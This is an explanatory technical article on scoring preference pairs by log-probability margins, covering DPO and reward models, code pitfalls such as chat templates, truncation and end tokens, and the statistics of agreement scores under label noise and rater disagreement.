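# Measuring agreement with human preference labels by log-probability margins

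## What the margin measures

A log-probability margin compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to two texts. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities can be used to calculate which of two answers to the same prompt the model makes more probable, and by how much. If people have already marked one answer as better, the margin is the log-probability of that answer minus the log-probability of the other. It is positive when the better answer has the higher log-probability, and the share of pairs with a positive margin measures how often the model agrees with the human labels. Researchers use this score to study how training on human preferences changes a model, and computing it requires no new answers or people to judge them.

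### From one preference pair to a margin

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two completions, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The preferred completion is 30 tokens long and recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water. The dispreferred completion is 20 tokens long and recommends a hot wash.

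Researchers call the model under evaluation the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over completions. Given the prompt, the policy outputs probabilities for the first token of an answer. Suppose "Blot" gets 0.2. With "Blot" appended to the prompt, "the" gets 0.5, and with "the" appended as well, "stain" gets 0.9. The probability of the three tokens in that order is the product, 0.09. The completion comes from the dataset, so at each step the evaluator looks up the probability of its next token instead of sampling one.

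The product of dozens of such probabilities is extremely small, so their natural logarithms are usually added instead. For the three tokens, the sum is −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −2.41. The same sum over a whole completion is its sequence log-probability, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is never above zero, and each additional token lowers it unless the policy gave that token a probability of 1.

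Suppose the preferred completion has a log-probability of −42 nats and the dispreferred one −38. The raw margin is the first minus the second, −4 nats, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) explains that a margin of zero means equal probabilities, and a margin of log 2 (about 0.69 nats) means that the preferred completion is twice as probable. At −4 nats, the policy makes the dispreferred hot-wash answer about 55 times as probable as the preferred cold-water answer.

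### Labels, reward models and preference training

The labels come from people who see a prompt with usually two completions and choose between them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes variants in which raters record a win, loss or tie, grade how much better one completion is, or rank four or more. Whatever the format, the data are reduced to prompts with one chosen and one rejected completion, which discards much of the information. If several people rated a pair, the label normally records only the majority choice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that most datasets either used a single rater or published only the aggregate. A label therefore does not show how close the choice was.

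Most methods that learn from such labels assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In this model, each completion has a hidden score, and the probability that a person prefers one completion to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies two of the model's assumptions, that only differences in score matter and that preferences are transitive (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C). According to the paper, real preferences violate both, so the model is a convenient approximation to how people choose.

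An explicit reward model estimates the hidden scores. Developers usually build one by adding a linear layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number per completion, then adjusting the weights to fit the Bradley–Terry probabilities to the labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model to train another model, the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then collect preference pairs and fit the reward model, and finally train the policy to write answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its fixed starting point, called the reference model.

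Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training widens the gap in log-probability between preferred and dispreferred completions relative to the gap under the reference model. In place of a separate model's reward, DPO uses an implicit reward, which is a constant β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) points out that explicit and implicit reward models can share their data, loss function and underlying language model, differing only in how they compute the reward. Every language model defines an implicit reward through the probabilities it assigns, so one can score preference pairs with a model that wasn't built for scoring.

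Applying the sigmoid to the raw margin of −4 gives 1.8%, the probability that the policy writes the preferred completion, given that it writes one of the two. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form, but its output is the probability that a person picks the preferred completion. The formulas don't imply any relationship between these two probabilities, so data are needed to show whether they are related in practice.

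### Three questions and the margins that answer them

Researchers use "the margin" to judge three different things: which completion the policy is more likely to produce, which completion training has made relatively more likely, and how well the model predicts human labels when used as a scorer. The wine-stain pair shows how much the answers can differ. The figures below add the log-probabilities under the reference model and, like the rest of the example, are invented.

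| Log-probability in nats | Preferred (30 tokens) | Dispreferred (20 tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −42 | −38 | −4 |
| Policy, per token | −1.4 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| Reference model | −47 | −39 | −8 |
| Policy minus reference model | +5 | +1 | +4 |

The raw margin is the right measure of which completion the policy is more likely to produce, and here it is negative. Chen and colleagues define a policy's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which it ranks the preferred completion first. They consider this more important in practice than any comparison of rewards, because users receive text from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. Dividing by length reverses the sign in the example, since the longer answer is more probable per token, but the length-normalised margin no longer measures which answer the policy is more likely to produce. Chen and colleagues report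 both versions and warn that the normalised one may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

Even the raw margin compares only the two texts in the pair. A log-probability of −38 nats is a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁷, so the policy will almost certainly write neither answer word for word. The win rate measures how good the policy's own answers are by how often a judge prefers them to a baseline's. Chen and colleagues therefore say that they use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does inside a model, and that they do not advocate it as a measure of model quality.

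The reference-normalised margin measures the effect of training. It is the raw margin under the policy minus the raw margin under the reference model, and in the example it is +4. The hot-wash answer was about 3,000 times as probable as the cold-water answer before training, and only about 55 times as probable afterwards. Training moved the policy toward the label, but not far enough to change the order. The pair therefore counts as a success for reward accuracy, which requires the preferred completion to have the higher implicit reward, but as a failure for ranking accuracy.

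Loose wording makes it easy to confuse a change in the margin with the raw margin itself. Rafailov and colleagues describe a DPO update as one that increases the relative log-probability of preferred to dispreferred responses. A rise in the raw margin from −8 to −4 fits that description, so it doesn't imply that the preferred response ends up the more probable of the two.

The margin also doesn't show which of its two log-probabilities changed. In the table both completions gained probability, but the reference-normalised margin would still be +4 if the preferred completion had lost 1 nat and the dispreferred one 5. This problem affects work on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow data a model was fine-tuned on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures the effect by a margin between misaligned and aligned answers of matched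 length, on prompts unrelated to the training data. Where both log-probabilities are available, it reports the one for the misaligned answers directly, because the probability of the aligned answers can shift for reasons unrelated to misalignment. The alternative to the margin was a model acting as judge, but its scores clustered on about ten values, so a pass rate at a fixed threshold mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. The margin varies continuously and can be differentiated with respect to the model's weights.

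The best score for predicting labels is the one that agrees with them most often on pairs not used in training. The candidates include the raw, length-normalised and reference-normalised margins, and the scores of an explicit reward model. Li notes that agreement depends on the model, the scoring rule and the distribution of pairs, so changing any of the three can change the result. Using log-probability per token, eight Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters agreed with the labels on between 61% and 77% of 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, the benchmark that Lambert and colleagues released, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These models therefore carry some information about the labels, but Li cautions against calling it a preference, because likelihood also reflects how common a phrasing is and the answer's length and formatting.

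*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tests how weak the link between typical and preferred answers can be. It scores an answer by its log-probability as human writing minus its log-probability under a model. This score has the form of an implicit reward, with an estimate of how people write in place of the policy. Such scores identified human-written answers but agreed only weakly with preference labels. When the compared answers had lengths within the same ten-word band, agreement dropped to chance or reversed, so length seems to account for most of the weak agreement. The result concerns one family of scores and does not contradict the 61–77% that Li found with another, on a benchmark whose rejected answers often contain planted bugs or plain errors.

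### Where the comparison comes from

Linguists used likelihood comparisons before anyone applied them to chatbots. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues with pioneering the method in 2016. They took minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable, and checked whether the model gave the acceptable one the higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) scaled this up to 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". GPT-2, then a leading model, gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in 81.5% of pairs, and individual human raters agreed with the labels in 88.6%.

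Warstadt and colleagues wrote that probability can stand in for acceptability only if the comparison controls for other things that affect probability, such as length and word choice. They built each pair from two sentences that have the same number of entries from their vocabulary and differ in at most one entry. The two answers about the wine stain differ in length, wording and content, as do most pairs of chatbot answers. Linguists still use pairs that hold nearly everything constant. For example, Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, take the difference between the summed log-probabilities of two word orders of the same sentence and treat it as the model's preference for one order.

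The practice then spread from sentences to answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse reply, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category, and used the language model's probabilities to choose between the replies. Because the replies differed greatly in length, they subtracted from each reply's log-probability the log-probability of the same reply without the question, a method used earlier to evaluate GPT-3 on several tasks. This changed the results on their comparisons significantly compared with the more usual per-token average. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, they followed the official rule, which compares total probabilities. So in 2021 three scoring rules were already in use for what looked like the same measurement.

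In 2023, several papers made the comparison a training objective. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) scored each response by its log-probability per token and penalised the model whenever a worse response scored above a better one. They noted that the trained model could also serve as a reward model, with the same per-token score as the reward. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted an earlier method, SLiC, to rank texts by human preference instead of similarity to a reference text. Their loss uses the raw margin and falls to zero only when the preferred text leads by a set amount, which was 1 nat in their experiments. DPO, which appeared in the same month, uses the reference-normalised margin.

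Chen and colleagues group RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO among the methods meant to produce high ranking accuracy, but the three would train the model differently on the wine-stain pair. RRHF's ranking loss is already zero because the cold-water answer has the higher log-probability per token. SLiC-HF's loss is still 5, because that answer trails by 4 nats in total log-probability and the method requires it to lead by 1. The DPO loss is lower than at the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, and it would keep falling as the margin widened, even if the cold-water answer never became the more probable of the two.

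## Computing the log-probabilities and the margins

Each margin combines sequence log-probabilities. A model computes each one in a single pass over the text. The code is about ten lines, but small mistakes in it can change a margin by more than the margin's own size.

### From text to a log-probability

The evaluator puts the prompt into the model's chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, as in the conversations the model was trained on. The formatted prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the next token is the first token of the completion. The evaluator then adds the completion and an end token, which the model uses to stop writing. The tutorial *multiturn tokenization* does this for a small Qwen2.5 chat model, converting the prompt and completion to tokens separately and then joining the two lists.

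The model processes the joined sequence in one forward pass. At each position it outputs a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the log-softmax function converts these scores into log-probabilities. The logits at one position predict the token at the next, so the code has to shift them by one place. If the prompt is tokens 1 to 3 and the completion is tokens 4 and 5, the logits at position 3 score token 4 and those at position 4 score token 5. The logits at position 5 predict a token that isn't in the text, so the code drops them.

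At each remaining position, the code looks up the log-probability of the actual next token. It sets the values for prompt and padding tokens to zero, where padding tokens are filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length. It then adds up the rest to get the sequence log-probability.

```
def score(model, tokenizer, messages, answer):
    prompt = apply_chat_template(messages, open_assistant_turn=True)
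    prompt_ids = tokenizer.encode(prompt, add_special_tokens=False)
    answer_ids = tokenizer.encode(answer + end_token, add_special_tokens=False)
    ids = prompt_ids + answer_ids

    logits = float32(model(ids))[:-1]     # drop the last position
    targets = ids[1:]                     # drop the first token
    logp = log_softmax(logits) at targets # one number per token
    mask = 0 for prompt and padding, 1 for the answer

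    return sum(logp * mask), sum(mask)    # log-probability, token count
```

Turning off special tokens stops the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from adding a second start marker to the one in the template. Published training code follows the same steps. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* converts the logits to 32-bit numbers, removes the last position, applies the log-softmax and skips the first token. The equivalent function in EasyDeL, another training library, also masks the padding and returns the sum or the average per token, depending on a flag.

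Each pair needs two calls with the policy and, for some margins, two with the reference model. Both models should run with dropout off. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that log-probabilities aren't reproducible while it is active.

### Four margins from one pair

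In an invented example, the preferred completion y⁺ has n⁺ = 120 tokens and the dispreferred completion y⁻ has n⁻ = 80. The policy gives them log-probabilities of −132 and −96 nats, and the reference model gives them −138 and −97. In the formulas below, π is the policy's probability of a completion given the prompt, and π_ref is the reference model's.

| Margin | Formula | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|
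| Raw | log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) | −132 + 96 = −36 |
| Length-normalised | log π(y⁺)/n⁺ − log π(y⁻)/n⁻ | −1.10 + 1.20 = +0.10 per token |
| Reference-normalised | log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] | 6 − 1 = +5 |
| Length- and reference-normalised | log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)]/n⁺ − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]/n⁻ | 0.05 − 0.0125 = +0.0375 per token |

The same four log-probabilities count as disagreement with the label under the raw margin and as agreement under the other three. The raw margin is −36, largely because the preferred answer has 40 more tokens. The reference-normalised margin is positive because the reference model's raw margin was −41, so the policy has moved 5 nats towards the label. The code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* subtracts the reference model's raw margin from the policy's, and −36 + 41 gives the same +5.

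*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the average log-probability of a sequence as an implicit reward, without a reference model, so it compares completions by the length-normalised margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses both a reference model and length normalisation, dividing each completion's log-ratio by its own token count before subtracting. Dividing the finished margin of +5 by a single length would give a different quantity, which always has the same sign as the undivided margin.

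For DPO with β = 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted probability of 0.62 that a person prefers y⁺. With β = 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' DPO runs, the same pair gives 0.56. Changing β therefore changes the predicted probability but never the sign of the difference. A β chosen for sums doesn't suit per-token margins. Multiplying +0.0375 by 0.1 gives a probability of 0.501, and reaching 0.62 would require a β of about 13. Khorasani and colleagues use a separate coefficient for their per-token margin for this reason.

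### Errors in the text that the model reads

A missing or wrong chat template changes what the log-probabilities measure. Without the template's markers, a chat model may treat the prompt as a document to continue, and the log-probabilities then describe how likely each completion is as a continuation of that document. The usual symptom is a low log-probability on the first few tokens of both completions.

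You may not be able to spot a wrong template from the final score. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports a test of one explicit reward model on 985 prompts. The model agreed with slightly more of the labels under a wrong template (46.6%) than under the correct one (45.2%). It scored below chance with both and didn't use log-probabilities, but the same thing could happen with a margin. Printing one complete input, with its markers, is a more reliable check than the score.

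A missing space at the start of a completion can change the margin. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that one of the company's templates always makes the model begin its answer with a token that includes a leading space. If the evaluator supplies the answer without the space, its first token is a different one, to which the policy may assign a very low probability. The resulting drop in log-probability can differ between two completions that start with different words.

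Tokens can also merge across the boundary between prompt and completion. In an example from Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design*, a model completing a web address wrote a valid one when the prompt stopped at "http", but when the prompt stopped at "http:", it put a space in the middle of the address instead of continuing with two slashes. Tokenizers commonly store the colon and slashes as one token, so a prompt that ends in the colon produces a token sequence that was rare in training. An evaluator who split the text there would compute an unfairly low log-probability for the correct completion.

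Tokenising the prompt and answer as one text avoids an unnatural split where they meet, but one token may then span both, and the mask has to include or exclude all of it. Cerebras's DPO code has a function for tokenizers that give different results for joined and separate text. The difference can also arise inside the template. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two tools that fill in the same template, one by joining tokens and the other by joining strings. The opening bracket of the instruction marker was token 518 in one and 29961 in the other.

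The evaluator can test for a merge by tokenising the prompt alone and checking that both full sequences begin with those tokens. Templates that end with a special marker prevent most merges, because tokenisers keep these markers separate from ordinary text. For plain-text prompts, Huang and colleagues put a space at the start of every completion and none at the end of the prompt.

When the policy itself generated the completion, the tokens being scored can also differ from the ones it generated. Preference datasets usually store text, and the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) warns that decoding a model's tokens and tokenising the result again usually, but not always, returns the original tokens. Storing the generated token IDs avoids the problem.

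Reasoning models are harder to score because they write hidden reasoning before the answer, while most preference pairs contain only answers. If the policy begins its turn with reasoning 99% of the time, an answer that starts immediately loses at least 4.6 nats on its first token. This loss roughly cancels in the raw margin because both completions incur it. But dividing it by 120 tokens for one completion and 80 for the other raises the length-normalised margin in the example from +0.10 to about +0.12.

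Some templates insert an empty reasoning block, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows for Qwen3. If the block is part of the prompt, the log-probability is for an answer written without reasoning. If the evaluator supplies a reasoning text instead, the log-probability is for an answer that follows that particular text. Neither gives the total probability of the answer, which would require summing over every reasoning text the policy might have written. An unusually low first-token score, or an identical run of tokens at the start of both counted completions, suggests that the code is mishandling the block.

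### Errors in which tokens count

The end token must count for both completions or for neither. It can matter a great deal when the reference is a base model, one trained only to continue text. The documentation in AI2's *RewardBench* code repository has an example that scores the chat version of a small Qwen1.5 model against the base version. Suppose the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001. That token then adds 6.8 nats to a completion's log-ratio. If the code drops it from the preferred completion alone, a reference-normalised margin of +5 becomes −1.8.

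This error has several causes. Interconnects found that truncation in one tokenizer removed the last tokens of a sequence without adding an end token, even though the relevant setting was on. AI2's release notes list a fix for an end-token bug that affected a group of chat models. Many tokenizers also use the end token as padding, so code that masks padding by its token ID also masks the real end token. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token, although their main concern is that models trained without a visible end token never learn to stop. Checking the last counted token of each completion finds all of these cases.

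Truncation has a larger effect because it can remove dozens of tokens, usually from the longer answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of its TRL training library, limits the whole sequence, including the prompt, to 1,024 tokens by default, and keeps the start. With a 964-token prompt, only the first 60 tokens of each answer in the example would remain. If the log-probability were spread evenly over each answer, the totals would be −66 and −72, and the raw margin would change from −36 to +6.

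Keeping the end of the sequence causes a different failure, which jdebaer's *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs* describes in an earlier release of TRL. The code cut a padded batch to its last 1,024 positions, which for a very short answer could all be padding. The mask was then all zeros, and an undefined value appeared in the training log. A summed log-probability would be more misleading here. An empty sum is zero, the highest possible log-probability, so the missing answer would beat almost any real one. Hugging Face now plans to remove the `keep_end` option.

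Token counts that cluster at the length limit and scores that change when the limit is raised are both signs of truncation. Khorasani and colleagues leave out pairs that are too long when they fit part of their model, and Interconnects turned truncation off. Huang and colleagues instead shorten the prompt by removing the last paragraph of a post that is too long. They also found that a length limit taken from one dataset may not suit another. The example summaries for fine-tuning had at most 53 tokens, but completions in the preference pairs for the same task had up to 169.

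Forgetting to mask the prompt doesn't change the raw margin or the reference-normalised margin, because the prompt adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. A test on either margin would therefore miss the mistake. The length-normalised margin does change. With a 100-token prompt whose log-probability is −50, the averages in the example become −182/220 and −146/180, and the margin falls from +0.10 to −0.016.

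Forgetting the one-place shift is easier to notice, because the code then looks up each token in the prediction for the token after it, which makes the log-probabilities extremely low. A good test for this and several of the errors above is to generate an answer from the policy by always choosing the most probable token, and then score that answer. Every token should again be the most probable one, apart from occasional near-ties.

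### Errors in the numbers

Low-precision arithmetic is fast, but it rounds large sums coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. Rounding the four log-probabilities in a pair of this size could shift the reference-normalised margin by up to 1.5 nats, which is large relative to a margin of +5. A running total kept in this format can also stop changing. After −256 the next available number is −258, so adding a token with log-probability −0.9 leaves the total unchanged. Typical symptoms are whole-number totals and exact ties between different completions. Converting the logits to 32 bits before the log-softmax and keeping the sum in 32 bits prevents these errors.

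Even correct code produces some variation. Interconnects tested a well-implemented reward model on the same 985 prompts, and its agreement rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the batch size increased from 1 to 20. The report estimates an unavoidable error of 1–3% on most results of this kind. A serious bug can at first look like this normal variation. In one case, five identical copies of a text, run together through a reward model based on DeBERTa, received scores between −1.98 and −2.74 because the model's code handled batches incorrectly. In Huang and colleagues' tests, moving the padding from the right to the left changed the average reward of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by only about 0.0005. These figures all come from explicit reward models, so they are only a guide to log-probability margins. Small numerical changes can reverse the sign of a margin only if it was already close to zero.

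The policy and reference model may also use different tokenizers. If the code passes the policy's token IDs to a reference model with another vocabulary, the IDs stand for different tokens and the text becomes nonsense. The reference log-probabilities may then be near or below −10 nats per token, compared with perhaps −1 or −2 for a sensible answer. Tokenising the text separately for each model fixes the summed log-probabilities, which then refer to the same text. The margin with both corrections is still a problem, because the two models divide the answer into different numbers of tokens. Dividing both sums by the number of characters or bytes would give them a common unit, but the result would no longer be the per-token margin in the table. Using the policy as its own reference is a simple test of the subtraction code, since every reference-normalised margin should then be zero, apart from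 rounding.

Computing the margins requires access to the model's weights or an interface that scores supplied text. Many hosted models offer neither. Their interfaces return log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, perhaps with a few alternatives at each position. An evaluator could request the answer one token at a time, but any token missing from the alternatives would have no value. The missing tokens are the improbable ones that lower a total most, so leaving them out makes an answer look more probable than it is. Prompting the model to choose between the answers avoids the missing values but measures the choice it states, which may differ from the one its log-probabilities imply.

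### What RewardBench and TRL compute

RewardBench uses the reference-normalised margin for models trained with DPO. When the user names a reference model, the program switches to DPO scoring and counts a positive margin as a win. The implicit reward in Lambert and colleagues' formula also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels in the margin because it is the same for both completions. The current program takes the chat template from the model's tokenizer, whereas older examples in the repository name a template for each reward model. A repeated run could therefore use a different template from the original.

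TRL also automatically applies the model's template to examples stored as conversations, but leaves plain-text examples unchanged. It uses the policy from before DPO training as the reference model unless the user supplies one. The default loss uses summed log-probabilities with β = 0.1, and the "sigmoid_norm" option divides them by the number of tokens. A method's name isn't enough to identify the formula, since the documentation credits this option to SimPO, which has no reference model, but lists it among the losses based on a difference in rewards relative to a reference model.

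In other libraries, users make the choice through settings. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* has a setting for averaging the log-probabilities in the preference loss. Cerebras has a setting that ignores the reference model, and describes it in the code as assuming a reference that gives every response equal probability. Under that assumption, the reference-normalised margin equals the raw margin.

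TRL's training log reports reward accuracy as "rewards/accuracies". Its documented metrics don't include ranking accuracy, so an evaluator who wants that figure has to save the log-probabilities of each pair. The log contains "logps/chosen", which the documentation defines as the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens in the chosen completion. This could mean an average over tokens or an average of whole-sequence sums over the batch. An evaluator can usually tell which from the size of the number. The preferred completion in the example would appear as −1.1 if averaged over tokens and −132 if summed over the sequence.

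## Turning margins into an agreement score

The agreement score is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so 600 positive margins out of 1,000 give a score of 60%. Only the sign of each margin matters, so a margin of 0.1 nats counts as much as a margin of 50. The score is called ranking accuracy when the margins are raw or length-normalised, and reward accuracy when they are reference-normalised.

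### Ties and chance levels

Definitions differ on how to score a margin of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues give it full credit, because they only require the preferred completion to be at least as probable as the other. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives half credit, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. The scoring rule of Lambert and colleagues and a code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give none.

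Two different texts seldom have exactly the same log-probability, so the choice of how much credit to give a tie usually has little effect. The exception is the start of DPO training, when every reference-normalised margin is still zero. Reward accuracy is then 100% with full credit, 50% with half credit and 0% with none. Half credit is the best default because it gives a scorer with no information the same expected score as random guessing.

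Raters can also call a pair a tie. For these pairs, Chen and colleagues count the policy as correct if the probabilities it gives the two answers differ by less than 0.01. Taken literally, this rule would count a policy as correct on nearly every tie, because the probability of a whole answer is nearly always far below 0.01. Yet including the ties lowered one model's ranking accuracy from 42.1% to 36.4%, so they probably applied the tolerance to log-probabilities. Their main results leave out tied pairs.

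Random guessing scores 50% on pairs. With four answers to a prompt, it picks the best one 25% of the time and gets the full order right 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. Chen and colleagues require the exact order on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt, so their scores of 1–4% there aren't comparable with scores near 50% on pairs. Under the exact-order rule, a model that only swaps two neighbouring answers also gets no credit, even though it has five of the six pairs right.

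### How precise the score is

For a score p from n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. A score of 60% on 1,000 pairs, the sample size Chen and colleagues use for each dataset, is therefore uncertain by about ±3 percentage points. The same score would be uncertain by ±1 point on the 9,000 summary comparisons in RewardBench's older test sets, and a score of 75% would be uncertain by ±14 points on the benchmark's 37 hard pairs from MT Bench.

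The formula fails at 0% and 100% agreement, where it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Khorasani and colleagues use for agreement between raters, avoids this. For 1,864 agreements out of 1,864, it runs from 99.79% to 100%.

Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. Suppose an evaluator turns 1,000 rankings of four answers into 6,000 pairs, and the score is 60%. Treating the pairs as independent gives an uncertainty of ±1.2 points. But if the model always matched the human labels on either all six pairs from a prompt or none of them, the data would contain only 1,000 independent results, and the uncertainty would be ±3 points.

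Resampling whole prompts solves this problem. The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, keeps every pair belonging to each drawn prompt, and recomputes the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Khorasani and colleagues use 5,000 resamples in their study of rater agreement on HelpSteer3, whose training data contain 36,299 untied pairs from only 22,756 prompts.

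Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a paired test. Suppose model A scores 62% and model B scores 60% on the same 1,000 pairs. If the scores came from separate samples, the 2-point difference would be uncertain by ±4.3 points. Because the models share the same pairs, only pairs on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. If there are 60 such pairs, with A right on 40 and B on 20, the uncertainty falls to ±1.5 points. McNemar's test gives the probability that 60 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, which is between 1% and 2%. If the models instead disagreed on 300 pairs, split 160 to 140, the same 2-point difference could easily be chance.

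When pairs share prompts, the evaluator can apply the same resampling to the difference between two models' scores by scoring both models on each resample. Comparing each model with a common baseline doesn't replace this direct comparison. Khorasani and colleagues measure several training methods against the same DPO model and note that these results don't directly test one method against another.

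### Comparing only within a prompt

The agreement score depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model assigns implicit rewards of 5 and 4 to the preferred and dispreferred answers to one prompt, and 1 and 0 to those for another. Both margins are positive, so the score is 100%. Pooling the rewards and comparing every preferred answer with every dispreferred one would lower the score to 75%, because the second prompt's preferred answer (1) has a lower reward than the first prompt's dispreferred answer (4).

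The difference between the prompts may have nothing to do with quality. The DPO reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt, β log Z(x), which cancels between two answers to the same prompt but not between answers to different prompts. Computing this term is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over all possible completions, and the labels don't determine it because raters only compared answers to the same prompt.

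Pooled log-probabilities are even less informative, because a one-line answer might have a log-probability of −5 and an essay −500, regardless of their quality. The same problem affects any fixed cutoff for a "good" reward and any correlation between rewards and quality ratings across prompts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later behaviour, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

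### Labels as measurements with error

Even a perfect scorer would disagree with some labels, because some labels are wrong. Let a be the share of pairs on which the policy favours the truly better answer, and suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the policy's errors. The policy agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong:

observed score = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

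With a = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the observed score is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect policy would score 1 − ε, or 75%. Label errors multiply differences between models by 1 − 2ε, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5. Random label errors pull every score toward 50% but never past it, so they can't explain a score of 42%.

If ε is known, the evaluator can solve for the true agreement, a = (score − ε)/(1 − 2ε). A score of 60% with ε = 0.25 gives 70%. The correction also widens the uncertainty from ±3 points to ±6, before allowing for error in ε.

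A policy can score higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. Two raters who each err independently with probability ε agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 62.5% for ε = 0.25. A perfect policy scores 75% against either of them, because only the rater makes mistakes. Taking the majority vote of three such raters lowers the label's error rate to about 16% and raises the maximum score to 84%.

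Estimates for widely used datasets imply substantial label error. Lambert and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the ceiling on agreement at 60–70% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) and OpenAI's summary comparisons, because annotators disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If all of those labels had been reversed at random, a perfect policy would score 61%.

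Disagreement is easier to measure where several people rated each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings for two such datasets. Raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so label noise affects a score on that release less than these figures suggest.

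Individual raters can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how often one person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. For the median rater, this happened on more than half of similar prompt pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so these differences aren't necessarily all errors.

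### When raters disagree without making mistakes

The formula assumes that every pair has a better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements came from differences in taste or from unclear prompts. In one pair, a person asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

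*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common assumption, better suited to such pairs, that each label is a random draw from a population's opinions. If 55% of people prefer the long answer, 45% of single labels will favour the short one, and none of those labels is a mistake. "True agreement" then means agreement with the majority, and ε varies from pair to pair.

Because of this variation, two policies with the same true agreement can score differently. Suppose 95% of people agree on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half. The average ε is still 0.25, and a policy that always sides with the majority still scores 75%. But a policy that sides with the majority on 90% of pairs no longer always scores 70%. It scores 74% if all its errors are on the contested half and 66% if they are all on the clear half.

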